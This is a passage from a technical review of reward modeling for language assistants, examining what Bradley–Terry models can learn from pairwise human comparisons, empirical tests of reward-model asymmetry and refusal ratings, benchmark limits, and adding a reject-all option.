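Feedback counts therefore miss both satisfied users who see no reason to comment and dissatisfied users who leave. Lin and colleagues publish only the relative frequency of thumbs and written feedback, so we can't tell from their figures how many Copilot users gave any feedback at all. AI judges can't simply replace the missing feedback either. According to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), revisions that used users' feedback fixed more errors, but AI judges often preferred revisions made without it.

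This problem is worst for must-be attributes such as factual accuracy. People rarely check what they take for granted, so an answer with an invented citation can get the same thumbs up as one with a real citation. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

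## What a Bradley–Terry model can and cannot learn from comparisons

Developers can pay people to compare answers carefully and catch failures that user feedback misses, but a reward model still has to learn from those choices how much each failure matters. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a satisfaction asymmetry, even though its formula treats the two answers symmetrically, but comparisons often contain too little information to measure the asymmetry's size.

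### A score can follow any satisfaction curve

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two scores, but it doesn't restrict how each score depends on an answer's attributes. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) let the score be any function of the prompt and the answer, so it can follow any of Kano's satisfaction curves. In the made-up example below, each attribute has three levels.

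| Attribute | Score when failing, adequate, excellent | Adequate beats failing | Excellent beats adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-be | −4, 0, 0 | 98% | 50% |
| One-dimensional | −1, 0, 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Attractive | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 73% |

A reward model with plenty of these comparisons would learn the bend in the must-be and attractive curves.

Many attributes, however, have only two levels, such as whether a cited paper exists. If a must-be attribute raises the score from −1 to 0 and an attractive one raises it from 0 to 1, people choose the better answer 73% of the time in both cases. The size of the gap can be inferred from their choices, but not whether the better answer prevents annoyance or adds pleasure. A developer who only wants to train a good assistant needs the right gap but doesn't need to know the Kano category.

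### No fixed zero

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction, and the constant can differ for every prompt. The scores therefore have no fixed point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If two summaries score 2.0 and 0.5, both may be excellent, or both may contain invented citations.

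The missing constant does not affect the training step. It multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows the same cancellation in direct preference optimization. But the constant matters when a company wants to know whether the best available answer is good enough to show a user.

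In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note that the scores become unique if developers already know the score of one reference answer, which an outside option could provide. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts could replace the many unknown constants with a single one, but they wouldn't establish a threshold for acceptability, because someone can judge that a summary is better than a poem without finding either acceptable.

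### The unit depends on how noisy choices are

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a simple account of choice. A person perceives each answer's true score plus a random error, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the formula exactly.

The spread of the errors therefore sets the unit of the score. Someone who cared twice as much about everything, but whose judgments were twice as erratic, would make each choice just as often. This is harmless if the errors have the same spread for every attribute, because a failure that matters eight times as much as an extra still gets a score gap eight times as large. But some attributes are much easier to judge than others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an obvious spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice. People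 reject both almost every time, so their choices make the two look equally important.

Failures that are hard to see cause the opposite problem. Suppose an invented citation lowers satisfaction by 8 units and a helpful extra raises it by 1, but only 30% of annotators check the citation. The others see no difference in quality and choose at random. The answer with the real citation then wins about 65% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.6. The reward model would learn that the citation matters less than the extra. If the invented citation lowered satisfaction by 16 units, the win rate would still be about 65%.

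Ratings wouldn't solve this problem, because an annotator who misses the invented citation will also rate the answer too highly.

### Two assistants with the same win rate

Even when people notice every failure, large gaps are hard to measure. Suppose assistant A always meets a must-be attribute and never provides an attractive one, so satisfaction with its answers is always 0. Assistant B delights the user 90% of the time, for a satisfaction of 1, and fails the must-be attribute 10% of the time, for a satisfaction of −L. Suppose also that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, with satisfaction as the score. B's mean satisfaction and its share of wins against A are

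mean = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L

share of wins = 0.9 × σ(1) + 0.1 × σ(−L).

| | L = 8 | L = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| B's mean satisfaction | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Comparisons that B wins | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| How often B's failing answer beats A's answer | About once in 3,000 | About once in 9 million |

B is slightly better than A on average if L is 8 and clearly worse if L is 16. It wins the same share of comparisons either way, so a ranking by win rate would put B first in both cases.

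A reward model scores individual answers, so it can give B's failures a separate, low score, but the comparisons provide almost no evidence of how low that score should be. Even if L is 8, developers would need about 9,000 direct comparisons between a failing answer and A's answer for a 95% chance of seeing the failing answer win at least once. If L is 16, they would need about 27 million.

Training also slows as the gap between two scores grows. At a gap of 8, the model assigns a probability of only 0.0003 to the lower-scored response being preferred, and the gradient that widens the gap is just as small, even if the true gap is 16.

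If the failing answer never wins, it has no best finite score. Fang and colleagues describe a condition for finite scores that Ford proved in 1957. However one divides the answers into two groups, at least one answer in each group must beat an answer in the other. Otherwise, widening the gap between the groups always improves the fit. Developers can add a penalty on large scores to get a finite result, but the size of the gap then depends partly on the penalty they chose.

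The result also depends on the assumed distribution of errors. Sun and colleagues note that normally distributed errors lead to a different model, associated with the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Suppose people prefer an answer with an extra 73% of the time and choose a failing answer once in 3,000 comparisons. The failure would matter 8 times as much as the extra under the Bradley–Terry model, but about 5.5 times as much under Thurstone's. For a failure that wins once in 9 million comparisons, the ratios would be 16 and about 8.4. Comparisons of these answers alone can't show which model is right.

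### Building a large gap from smaller ones

If some answers are of intermediate quality, a reward model can still estimate a large gap by estimating the small gaps between neighbouring answers and adding them up.

For example, suppose a wrong page number lowers satisfaction by 2 units, a wrong author by 4, a real paper that doesn't support the claim by 6, and an invented paper by 8. People would choose the better of two neighbouring answers 88% of the time. With 100 comparisons at each of the four steps, the estimate of the full gap of 8 would typically be off by about 0.6. A gap of 16 would take eight steps and 800 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.9. A few hundred comparisons would therefore be enough to distinguish L = 8 from L = 16.

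Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically and recommend comparing answers with fairly similar scores. A small error in the estimated probability of a choice distorts the estimated score gap about 300 times as much when the gap is 8 as when it is 2.

A large gap between two answers makes their order obvious but the size of the gap hard to estimate. Pukdee and colleagues find that larger gaps make learning easier, which is consistent with this because they measure whether the reward model puts answers in the right order.

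How developers collect training data determines whether it includes the intermediate steps. If both answers come from an assistant that fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, only 1% of comparisons involve two failing answers. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, the share is 1 in 10,000. Most steps in the citation example require comparing two failing answers, so ordinary data from a good assistant would contain very few of them. Developers could produce more by writing answers with mild and severe versions of the same failure.

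Some failures, such as revealing a user's password, have no mild version. Developers could instead compare a failing answer that has many attractive extras with a plain answer that avoids the failure. This doesn't work if people follow a non-compensatory rule, under which no amount of extras makes up for the failure.

Whitfill and Slocum also object that most data sets compare any given pair of answers only once, and a single choice can't show whether people would prefer the winner 60% or 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues partly address this problem. A neural network can pool comparisons of different answers that share features, so a thousand pairs that each contain one wrong date work somewhat like a thousand repetitions of one comparison. The researchers prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the estimated gaps between scores approach the true ones for most answers as comparisons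 accumulate. The proof assumes that the true scores exist and that errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pooling should work much better for common failures such as wrong dates than for rare ones such as a dangerous drug dose.

Pukdee and colleagues used artificial data with known scores to test how the choice of comparisons affects a reward model's accuracy. Accuracy was poor when the rejected answers came almost entirely from either the bottom or the top of the score range. A reward model may therefore learn little about answers between those extremes from a data set full of terrible rejected answers.

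### When the order of answers is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that if a reward model ranks answers correctly, it doesn't need to get the gaps between their scores right. As an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, they train an ordinary classifier to predict, from an answer alone, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the score.

When an assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks one, the reward model only needs to rank them in the right order. A reward model that recognises B's failures would pick B's answer when it is delightful and A's when B's fails, whether L is 8 or 16.

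The size of the gaps between scores matters when training shapes a general way of answering. Suppose B delights users by adding remarks from memory but can't predict which ones will be wrong. Training can then only encourage or discourage such remarks as a whole. Raising the score of a failure from −16 to −2 keeps the answers in the same order but raises B's mean from −0.7 to +0.7, so training would encourage the remarks instead of discouraging them.

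Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this problem. No training method can always find the best available assistant if it uses only ordinal data, which record which answer people preferred but not by how much. In their example, one assistant is better by 0.2 units on each of two prompts, while another is better by 100 units on a third because it avoids a medical error. The first wins two of the three comparisons, but the second is far better overall.

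They also show that training makes trade-offs between prompts. During a run of direct preference optimization, the average loss on 100 held-out comparisons fell, but the loss on 27 of them rose. This doesn't show that the trade-offs were bad.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) find that even unlimited, error-free comparisons don't remove the problem. They treat an assistant as a set of strategies learned in its initial training, plus a rule for choosing among them for each prompt. Later training changes only the rule, and the assistant can't always recognise the best strategy for a prompt. In the worst case, the best possible assistant outperforms the one trained on comparisons by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

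The problem arises because a strategy can be best overall without being best on any single prompt. Similarly, when L is 16, Assistant A loses on nine prompts out of ten but is better on average.

Zhao and colleagues argue that this could discourage careful reasoning. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one of which included rechecks or revisions of earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, usually preferred the more direct answer. That is reasonable when both answers are correct, but discouraging rechecking does harm on other questions, where it would have caught an error. People may judge differently, so this is only suggestive evidence about human comparisons.

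### Whether choice errors reveal strength of feeling

These impossibility proofs assume error-free choices, where a person always picks the better answer even if the difference is tiny. Bradley–Terry models infer preference strength from disagreement and inconsistency in people's choices, which in theory is enough. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if everyone has the same preferences and makes Bradley–Terry errors, many repeated comparisons reveal how strongly people prefer each answer to the others. The dispute is therefore about whether real errors reliably reflect how much people care.

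Zhao and colleagues point out that developers mostly can't verify the assumptions about errors and would need to know in advance how errors relate to strength of feeling. They also prove that knowing this relationship may not be enough. If the chance of choosing an answer is its satisfaction divided by the total satisfaction of both answers, then answers worth 1 and 2 produce the same choices as answers worth 10 and 20. Comparisons therefore show the ratio of satisfaction within each prompt but not how much satisfaction is at stake, so they can't determine which prompts deserve priority in training.

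Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence against the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that errors are logistic. Five annotators said how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other in more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than they would under the logistic distribution that Whitfill and Slocum say the model implies. This test is weak because the model assumes logistic errors only in repeated judgments of the same pair. It doesn't predict how the difference in value between two answers varies from pair to pair.

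### When a mild majority outvotes a minority

An answer may fail one user in a way that is only a matter of taste to another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. But a minority of users need that information to work out how to afford college.

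Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of satisfaction when the answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 8 units. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 0.8. But if each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the answer that mentions the grant wins only about 41.5% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.34 lower than the one that leaves it out. If the minority gained 16 units instead, mentioning the grant would raise average satisfaction by 2.4, but the win rate would hardly change because the minority already chooses that answer almost every time.

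Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when users differ in ways not captured in the reward model's input, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Averaging accurate satisfaction ratings would instead rank answers by average satisfaction. The problem shrinks if the prompt mentions the student's income, because the reward model can then score the answer differently for each income group.

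Changing the training method can reduce the loss but can't always remove it. Gölz and colleagues put each user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, with a number β for how closely choices follow satisfaction. If each user makes only one comparison, then in the worst case the best achievable average satisfaction exceeds what any method achieves by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

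When β is 8, the factor is about 4, so even the best method may achieve only a quarter of the highest possible average. Standard RLHF can do considerably worse, especially when a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point. These are worst-case results, not estimates of how much real users lose.

Identifying the groups from their choices is also difficult. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that comparisons can almost always identify two groups if there are at least five answers and people compare every pair, but ordinary training data, with two answers to most prompts, fall far short of that. Given this proof, Raheja and Pochhi's report that pairwise choices can't reveal the different types of annotator, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers, is too strong as a general rule.

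### Preferences that no set of scores can fit

When users disagree, the majority's preferences can also form a cycle. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example. A third of people rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because answer 1 would have to score higher than itself. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers the same score.

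Asymmetric satisfaction doesn't cause preference cycles by itself, because the satisfaction curve still gives each answer one score. Some non-compensatory rules can cause them. Suppose someone picks the more accurate answer if the difference in accuracy exceeds 7 points, and the friendlier one otherwise. Three answers have accuracies of 90, 85 and 80, and the less accurate an answer is, the friendlier it is. This person prefers the 85 answer to the 90 and the 80 to the 85, but also prefers the 90 to the 80. The simpler rule of rejecting every answer with an invented citation produces no cycle.

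A Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit preferences even when they have a clear order, because it also constrains how strong they can be. If people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 by three to one, and answer 2 to answer 3 by two to one, the model requires that they prefer answer 1 to answer 3 by six to one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model always fits if the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently of each other. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen answers to its frequency among rejected ones. They warn that the model may fit badly when developers create the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, for example to correct a false citation.

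When choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often. Much of the error may therefore fall on rare failures. In an experiment by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 artificial comparisons, the average error in predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the choices fitted the model and 6.6 points when they didn't.

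Two proposals deal with cycles, but neither measures how much people care. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with one that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people will prefer. It can represent cycles because it doesn't give each answer a score. Training then looks for an assistant that no rival beats more than half the time. Between assistants A and B alone, this method would choose B even when L is 16, because B wins 65.8% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model that had learned the correct gaps would choose A.

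Xiao and colleagues keep the reward model and show that, when at most one person judges each pair, it can still give the highest score to an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative, if one exists. When several people judge a pair, they recommend recording only the majority's choice. This keeps the majority winner's score highest but treats 51 votes out of 100 the same as 99, which discards the main evidence a Bradley–Terry model has about the size of the gap between two answers.

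### Limits of the model and limits of comparisons

Some of these problems come from the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers could avoid them with a different model. Others affect every method that learns only from comparisons.

| Problem | Which methods have it |
|---|---|
| The odds for different pairs must multiply | Bradley–Terry models |
| Cycles are impossible to represent | All models that give each answer one score, including Thurstone's |
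| The size of a gap depends on the assumed errors | All methods that infer strength of feeling from how often people choose an answer |
| Near-certain choices reveal little about large gaps | All methods that use only comparisons, unless the data contain intermediate answers |
| There is no acceptability threshold | All methods that use only comparisons between answers |
| A mild majority can outvote a minority with more at stake | All methods that use only anonymous comparisons, to different degrees |
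| Annotators overlook failures | All methods that rely on the same annotators, including ratings |

For must-be attributes, the most serious problems are large gaps, the missing threshold and overlooked failures. A more flexible formula solves none of them. Developers would need to choose different answers to compare, ask people for more than a preference, or help them check the answers.

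## Tests of trained reward models for asymmetry

Researchers can test a trained reward model by giving it answers of different quality and comparing the scores. These tests suggest that reward models distinguish more finely among good one-word answers than among bad ones, and that they often rank ways of refusing a request differently from how users rank them. The cause is much less clear, because a mismatch with users' satisfaction could come from the Bradley–Terry form, from the comparisons developers collected, or from how the neural network generalises to new answers.

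### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every possible one-token answer. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or part of a word, and these models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Nine of the ten ranked in the top 20 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher.

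One small model gave its highest scores to variations of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. Another model from the same developer put "freedom" first and many fragments of computer code near the bottom. In both, the best answer scored about 10 points above the average token, and the worst only 4 to 5 points below it. All ten models' scores were skewed this way, though in one the skew was barely noticeable. This alone is weak evidence about satisfaction asymmetry, because the average token is a meaningless fragment rather than an adequate answer.

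In a second analysis, Christian and colleagues used only words that a standard list rates for emotional tone, from −5 to 5. For each model, they fitted one line through the positive words and another through the negative words. A steeper slope means the reward changes more with each step in tone. They repeated the analysis with two other questions.

| The question asks for | Words with the steeper slope on average | Models that fit the pattern |
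|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing ever | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| The best thing ever | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | Negative | 5 of 10 |

For the "greatest" question, the difference between the slopes was statistically significant (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05). However, the test treats the ten models as independent, and eight of them came from three developers.

The "worst" question turns negative words into good answers, and on average the steeper slope moved to the negative side. It would have stayed on the positive side if a quirk of the word list had caused it, so the shift suggests that reward models separate good answers more finely than bad ones. The evidence for this shift is weaker, since only half the models showed it.

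This looks like the opposite of a must-be attribute, whose satisfaction curve is steep below neutral and flat above it. But "massacre" and "mistake" are both useless answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a user has little reason to care which is worse. To measure a satisfaction asymmetry, researchers also need an adequate answer as a baseline, and a question this open has no obvious one.

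### Why "best" is not the reverse of "worst"

Christian and colleagues found that many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "best" question and the "worst" question, while a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The reward models therefore weren't scoring words only by how positive they were, since that would make every good answer to the "best" question a bad answer to the "worst" question.

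Part of the explanation is probably that a response has to make sense before its tone matters. A fragment of code answers neither question, while "love" and "despair" each answer one. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may evaluate answers along several dimensions. But the pattern doesn't show that they have separate scales for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, because a single score can also vary with the question.

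Christian and colleagues also suggest that reward models may score bad answers coarsely partly because developers usually ask annotators which answer is better, not which is worse. In the psychological research they cite, people choose between an exciting holiday with serious drawbacks and a plainer one with few strengths or weaknesses. They tend to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. Asking for the better answer might similarly draw annotators' attention to strengths and away from failures.

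The Bradley–Terry formula can't produce this effect by itself. Naming B as the worse answer creates the same training record as naming A as the better one, so the wording of the question matters only if it changes how people rank the two answers. Christian and colleagues did not test this. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning annotators to answer either "which is better?" or "which is worse?" about the same pairs, then training two reward models from the same starting network, one on each group's judgments. If the conjecture is right, the model trained on "which is worse?" should distinguish more finely among bad answers.

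### From single words to full answers

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people's choices on EloEverything, a website that asks visitors which of two things, such as sliced bread and a bike lane, they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between people and models was 0.19 for the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest.

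Both figures are low, and the difference between them may partly reflect how often items appeared in the website's comparisons. One item had appeared in 3,195 comparisons and others in only six, so some human rankings are much more reliable than others. If unpopular items appeared less often, their rankings would be noisier, and agreement would be lower even with a perfect reward model.

For longer answers, the researchers used a search algorithm to find token sequences that one reward model scored very high or very low. Code fragments again scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, while answers calling the matter subjective scored well on both. But the researchers did not measure sensitivity to good and bad answers at this length. A one-word answer also can't contain both an invented citation and a useful insight, so these results don't show how reward models weigh a failure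 against an extra.

### How people and reward models rate refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people and reward models on the same types of full answer, which is closer to ordinary use. They showed 480 people in the United States 3,840 answers to requests that could be harmless or malicious, such as a request for classic jokes. Each participant imagined a particular motive, such as compiling a coffee-table book or finding material to offend a group.

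GPT-4o wrote five types of answer to each request: full compliance, partial compliance, redirection to a safer topic, refusal with an explanation, and direct refusal. Partially compliant answers gave general information without useful specifics and without saying that anything had been left out. Each participant saw four fully compliant answers and one of each of the other types. The averages below are on seven-point scales and come from the published regression coefficients.

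| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 |

People distinguished between degrees of failure. A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with full compliance, about two and a half times as much as partial compliance did. But the experiment didn't include answers that offered an unexpected extra, so it can't show whether satisfaction falls further after a failure than it rises after a pleasant surprise.

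Zheng and colleagues report that how well an answer matched people's expectations explained about 73% of the variation in satisfaction. Participants rated both immediately after reading the answer, so a halo effect could account for much of this relationship. The type of answer is a more reliable predictor because the researchers assigned it. It explained 22% of the variation in ethical appropriateness, while the user's motive explained only 0.04%.

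The paper also concludes that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. The regression behind this claim includes the motive, the type of answer, and whether the assistant had correctly complied or refused. The first two completely determine the third, so the regression can't separate their effects. Adding up the coefficients for each combination of motive and answer type avoids this problem and reverses the conclusion. Compared with full compliance, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.9 points when the motive was harmless and by just under 3 points when it was malicious.

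Zheng and colleagues then gave the same types of answer to five reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. People preferred partial compliance to every other alternative to full compliance, but the models often ranked it below every type of refusal. When the user's motive was malicious, several models gave their highest score to direct refusal, which people liked least. The models also disagreed with one another. For a set of openly harmful requests, two of them ranked full compliance first regardless of motive.

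The paper is not entirely consistent about partial compliance. It reports that the models often ranked this strategy last under all conditions, but also that they favoured full and partial compliance when an innocuous request had a harmless motive. The models' rankings may therefore differ most from people's when the motive is malicious. That difference isn't necessarily a fault, because developers may deliberately train reward models to favour refusal, even though participants liked full answers to malicious requests. Annotators may also dislike vague answers that conceal what they leave out.

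The reversed order suggests that the reward models learned from people with different priorities, or generalised poorly to these requests. The reversal is weak evidence that Bradley–Terry training loses information about how severe a failure is, because making the gap between two strategies too small would not have changed their order.

### What benchmarks measure

Most reward-model benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer scores higher. A reward model that scores an invented citation 0.1 points below a real one gets the same credit as one that scores it 8 points below. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's scores reflect how serious a failure is.

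RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and resist attractive formatting (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, 2026). In its hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more polished style. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 36 reward models with different networks, data sets and loss functions, and 34 of them got fewer than half of these comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. The models were fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the result shows how easily polish can outweigh a factual error.

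*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a better test of relative gaps. Its "Ties" subset has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one. It gets further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

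Suppose a model scores red at 3.0, green at 2.6 and a wrong answer at 1.0. The two correct answers differ by only 0.4, while the wrong answer is 1.6 below green, so the model passes both parts. If it scored red at 5.0 and green at 1.5 instead, the order would still be right, but the choice of colour would affect the score more than correctness, with a gap of 3.5 between red and green and only 0.5 between green and the wrong answer.

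The leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this subset. Two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 76 and 88. The Bradley–Terry form therefore doesn't prevent a reward model from learning that correctness matters more than a difference in taste. But the test checks only which gap is larger, not whether the ratio between the gaps matches people's satisfaction. Some researchers leave the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, omits it because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method.

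*MedPRMBench* (2026) tests models that score individual steps of medical reasoning, and it labels errors as minor, moderate, major or critical. Only 17 of its 6,500 evaluation examples are labeled minor, too few for a useful comparison with critical errors. A fixed rule assigned the labels, so they don't show how serious a physician would consider each mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compares how people and language models rate descriptions containing different kinds of error. With an image in view, people's average ratings for descriptions with the wrong colour and those with the wrong age differed by 20 points, while GPT-4o's differed by 2. GPT-4o gave these ratings directly as a general language model, so this wasn't a test of a reward model trained on comparisons. It does show that asking a model for direct ratings doesn't guarantee that it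 will weigh errors as people do.

RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 compare answers only within a prompt, so a reward model could do well on all three even if no single score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones across prompts.

### When coarse scores for bad answers matter

Coarse scoring of bad answers may do less harm during training than it appears to. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that answers scoring below the assistant's average generally don't become more likely. If the average score is 1, training will usually discourage an answer that scores −2, even if it should have scored −8. A failing answer that wrongly scores 2 is more dangerous, because training may encourage it and slow progress towards better answers.

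This reassurance holds only if bad answers don't share too many features with high-scoring ones. It doesn't hold for an assistant that can't tell its false remarks from its good ones, so the size of the penalty still matters in that case.

Shang and colleagues used their theory to adjust pairwise accuracy so that ranking mistakes don't count when all the rejected answers score below the assistant's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4. They measured improvement with another reward model instead of people's judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how satisfied users would have been.

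### Separating the three explanations

The one-word experiment can't show which part of training made the reward models less sensitive to bad answers, because the ten models differed in their networks, data and training methods. Two used quantile regression instead of ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and another scored several objectives separately before combining them. To find the cause, researchers need to change one part of training while keeping the others fixed.

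In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues isolated the network's influence by training reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of language model, with the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss. The Llama-based model gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based model to words about love and friendship. The difference narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. With another data set, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it.

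A reward model's scores therefore depend partly on what its network learned before it was trained on preferences. The follow-up did not measure whether the models distinguished among good answers more finely than among bad ones, but the researchers published the trained models, so others could check.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained two reward models with the same network and answer pairs. One learned only which answer people preferred, while the other also learned how strongly they preferred it. On RewardBench, the first model made 433 ranking errors and the second made 282. In these errors, the first model scored the worse answer an average of 3.8 points above the better one, compared with 0.5 points for the second.

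The smaller margin may be misleading because the second method includes a penalty that can shrink all the scores. Dividing every score by ten, for example, would shrink the margin tenfold without improving any judgment. Rescaling doesn't affect the error count, but the reported count of 282 conflicts with the paper's main results, where the accuracies for the same network, data set and method imply more than 430 errors on the full benchmark. Even if the improvement is real, the experiment changed both the information from annotators and the formula, so it can't show which change helped.

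| Test | What differed between the models | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, 2025 | Network, comparisons and training method | None of the three explanations |
| Zheng and colleagues | Network, comparisons and training method | None of the three explanations |
| Malik and colleagues, Ties | Network and comparisons, among their own Bradley–Terry models | Whether the Bradley–Terry form alone prevents larger gaps for errors than for taste |
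| Christian and colleagues, 2026 | Network only, in the main comparison | The network's influence on which values score highest |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Formula and detail of people's judgments | The network from the other two, but not the formula from the judgments |

A lack of failure examples in the training data could also be responsible. *Position* (2026) reports that three reward models for robots kept raising their scores during videos of robots failing, and argues that such models need more data on bad behaviour. This is plausible for assistants too, but the same models weren't retrained with more failures, so the test doesn't establish the cause.

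A direct test for assistants would use failing, adequate and excellent versions of the same answers. People would rate their satisfaction with each version, and other people would choose between pairs of them. Researchers could then train reward models on the choices and compare the score gaps between versions with the satisfaction gaps. If adding more comparisons between failing answers corrected the score gaps, the problem would lie in the original data. If only a different formula corrected them, the Bradley–Terry form would be the likelier cause. If the score gaps were right for the training answers but wrong for new ones, the network would probably be generalising poorly.

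## Asking people for more than a choice between two answers

A person who compares two answers usually knows more about them than which one they prefer. They may have disliked both, or found one far better than the other. Researchers have tried several ways to collect this extra information, but most measure either whether an answer is acceptable or how strongly people prefer it. Neither is enough to separate the harm done by a failure from the pleasure given by an extra feature.

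### Letting people reject every answer

The simplest addition is an outside option, a "reject them all" choice beside the candidate answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use it to give a reward model's scores the fixed zero that comparisons between answers lack. They treat rejection as another option with a score of its own and, as in the Bradley–Terry model, assume that random errors affect people's choices. Subtracting that score from all the others sets rejection at 0, so an answer's new score R shows how far it lies above or below the point of rejection. With J answers,

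P(choose answer i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J)).

Dividing the first line by the second leaves e^(Rᵢ), so

Rᵢ = log [P(choose answer i) / P(reject all)].

The score is positive when people choose the answer more often than they reject everything. In the made-up example below, 100 people judge two answers to each of two prompts.

| | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | A's score | B's score |
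|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0.69 | −1.10 |
| Second prompt | 12 | 2 | 86 | −1.97 | −3.76 |

People choose A six times as often as B on both prompts, so a Bradley–Terry model would learn the same reward gap of 1.79 from each. The outside option shows that A is acceptable on the first prompt and unacceptable on the second.

This zero is an acceptability threshold, which isn't the same as the neutral point in Kano's diagram. People may accept an answer that disappoints them because asking again is too much trouble. The threshold can also differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one.

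Very large failures remain hard to measure. If nobody ever chooses an answer when they can reject all the options, the data can't show how negative its score is.

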